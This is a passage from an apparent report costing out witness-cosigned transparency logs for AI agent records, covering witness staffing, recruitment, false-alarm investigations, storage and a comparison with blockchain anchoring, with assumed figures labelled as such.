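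According to Valsorda, witnesses are cheap enough for their operators to offer them free as a public service. The Geomys witness shares a machine with Tuscolo, so it adds almost no hardware cost. Google's test witness is more elaborate, with servers in several regions and a managed cloud database, but Google publishes no price for it. Companies that want guaranteed service have to contact the team.

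### What reliability costs

Reliability depends on people as well as machines. Google monitors its test witness, but a failure doesn't page anyone, and its production witness is still in preparation. Operators also have to update the software. Sigsum asked everyone who used its set-up scripts to upgrade one component because earlier versions of two tools, including the program that manages a witness, had bugs.

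Valsorda thinks one person working office hours can probably keep a certificate log available 99% of the time, which allows almost 22 hours of downtime in three months. If each of seven witnesses can do the same, their failures are independent, and auditors require five signatures, the company would be unable to get a valid checkpoint for about a minute and a half a month. The two spare witnesses would therefore make an expensive night shift unnecessary, unless a common fault stopped several witnesses at once or some were dishonest.

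Seven organisations still have to stay involved for years. Valsorda advises anyone starting a certificate log to plan for at least three years. A monitoring log's witnesses should probably plan for longer, since auditors may need their archived checkpoints after the company stops publishing new ones.

If each witness needs one working day of attention a month and a day of skilled work costs $1,000, seven witnesses would need 84 days a year, or roughly $84,000. If each also paid for a machine like Tuscolo's instead of sharing one it already had, the machines would add as much as $70,000. The number of days and the daily rate are assumptions, not published figures.

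### Recruiting witnesses and agreeing on rules

The history of existing networks suggests that finding independent organisations is harder than buying hardware. Fifteen ArmoredWitness devices are already running, but transparency.dev still lists clearer policies and more independent operators among its future work.

No published source gives the cost of persuading a regulator, two universities and a rival AI company to witness the same log. At the same assumed rate of $1,000 a day, ten days of legal and technical work for each of seven organisations would cost $70,000. Agreeing on the list of witnesses, the number of signatures and the procedure for replacing a member might take another 60 days, or $60,000. Spread over three years, the total would be about $43,000 a year.

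Most of this work has to happen only once if many companies use the same witnesses. A regulator that published one list and one quorum for all of them would save each company from repeating the negotiations. But a dispute about whether two witnesses are independent could easily take longer than 60 days.

### Investigating false alarms

Frequent checkpoints give software more chances to fail. The example's 10,080 submissions a day come to about 3.7 million a year. Most failures would be lost connections, which software can resolve by requesting the witness's stored size and retrying. A person has to investigate if a checkpoint stays missing or two roots conflict.

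If one submission in a million led to an investigation, and each investigation took four working days, there would be about four investigations a year, costing roughly $15,000 in total. At one in 10,000, there would be 368, costing almost $1.5 million. The 23 recorded failures of certificate logs don't help much in choosing between these rates, because they leave out small faults that operators fixed before anyone reported them.

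Submitting hourly would cut the number of submissions by a factor of 60. At the higher failure rate, the company would face about six investigations a year instead of 368. One broken server can cause many failed submissions, so real alarms would probably come in groups that investigators could handle together.

Restored backups would cause some of these investigations. Valsorda calls backups useless for a certificate log, but an engineer used to ordinary databases might restore one anyway.

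### Storing the entries

The company's own storage can be cheap or expensive, depending on the size of each entry. A billion entries would take up 512 gigabytes at the Agent Flight Recorder's 512 bytes per event, or 64 terabytes at the maximum record size in Sharif's format.

MerkleMap cites a price of $0.115 per gigabyte per month for storage in one of Amazon's managed databases. At that rate, a year's storage would cost about $700 for the small records and $88,000 for the large ones. Plain file storage would probably be cheaper, but extra copies would add to the cost. A second writer's log could add even more, since in experiments by Dai and colleagues such a log was almost three times as large as the original records.

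The company would have to pay for much of this storage even if it used no witnesses, because the law or its contracts would require it to keep the log. The hashes needed for proofs add little, about 64 gigabytes for a billion entries.

### Which cost dominates

For one company with its own seven witnesses, the yearly figures are as follows:

| Item | Yearly cost or amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to and from witnesses | 6 to 29 GB | Calculated from the message format |
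| One anchor a minute, as an alternative | $1,200 to $5,100 | Measured gas, with the study's secondary-network fee or November's Ethereum fee |
| Storage of a billion entries | $700 to $88,000 | Measured or maximum record size, with one published price |
| Attention to seven witnesses | $84,000 | Assumed staff time |
| Recruitment and agreement | $43,000 | Assumed staff time, spread over three years |
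| False alarms | $15,000 to $1.5 million | Assumed failure rates and staff time |

Staff time costs far more than traffic, and would even if the assumed staff costs were ten times too high, because the traffic would add very little to a company's internet bill. The comparison with storage is less certain, because a company with very large records could spend more on storage than on running its witnesses.

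The evidence can't show which kind of staff work costs the most. That depends mainly on how often witnesses and logs disagree by accident, and nobody has measured this for AI agents. A trial with seven witnesses and an honest company could measure this rate within a few months.

At November's fees, a single company would pay much less for anchors than for its own group of witnesses. If running and recruiting the witnesses still cost about $127,000 a year, roughly 25 companies would have to split that cost before each paid as little as it would for anchoring every minute on Ethereum. At the Ethereum fees that Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, witnesses would be cheaper even for one company. Anchors would also need someone to watch for delays and investigate them, so the cost of false alarms in the table isn't a reason to prefer either method.

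If 600 companies shared the seven witnesses, routine attention would cost each about $140 a year. Each company would still have to investigate its own false alarms, and this would then probably be its largest witnessing cost. Publishing hourly would reduce that cost, but a company could then fork up to 84,000 recent records instead of about 1,400.
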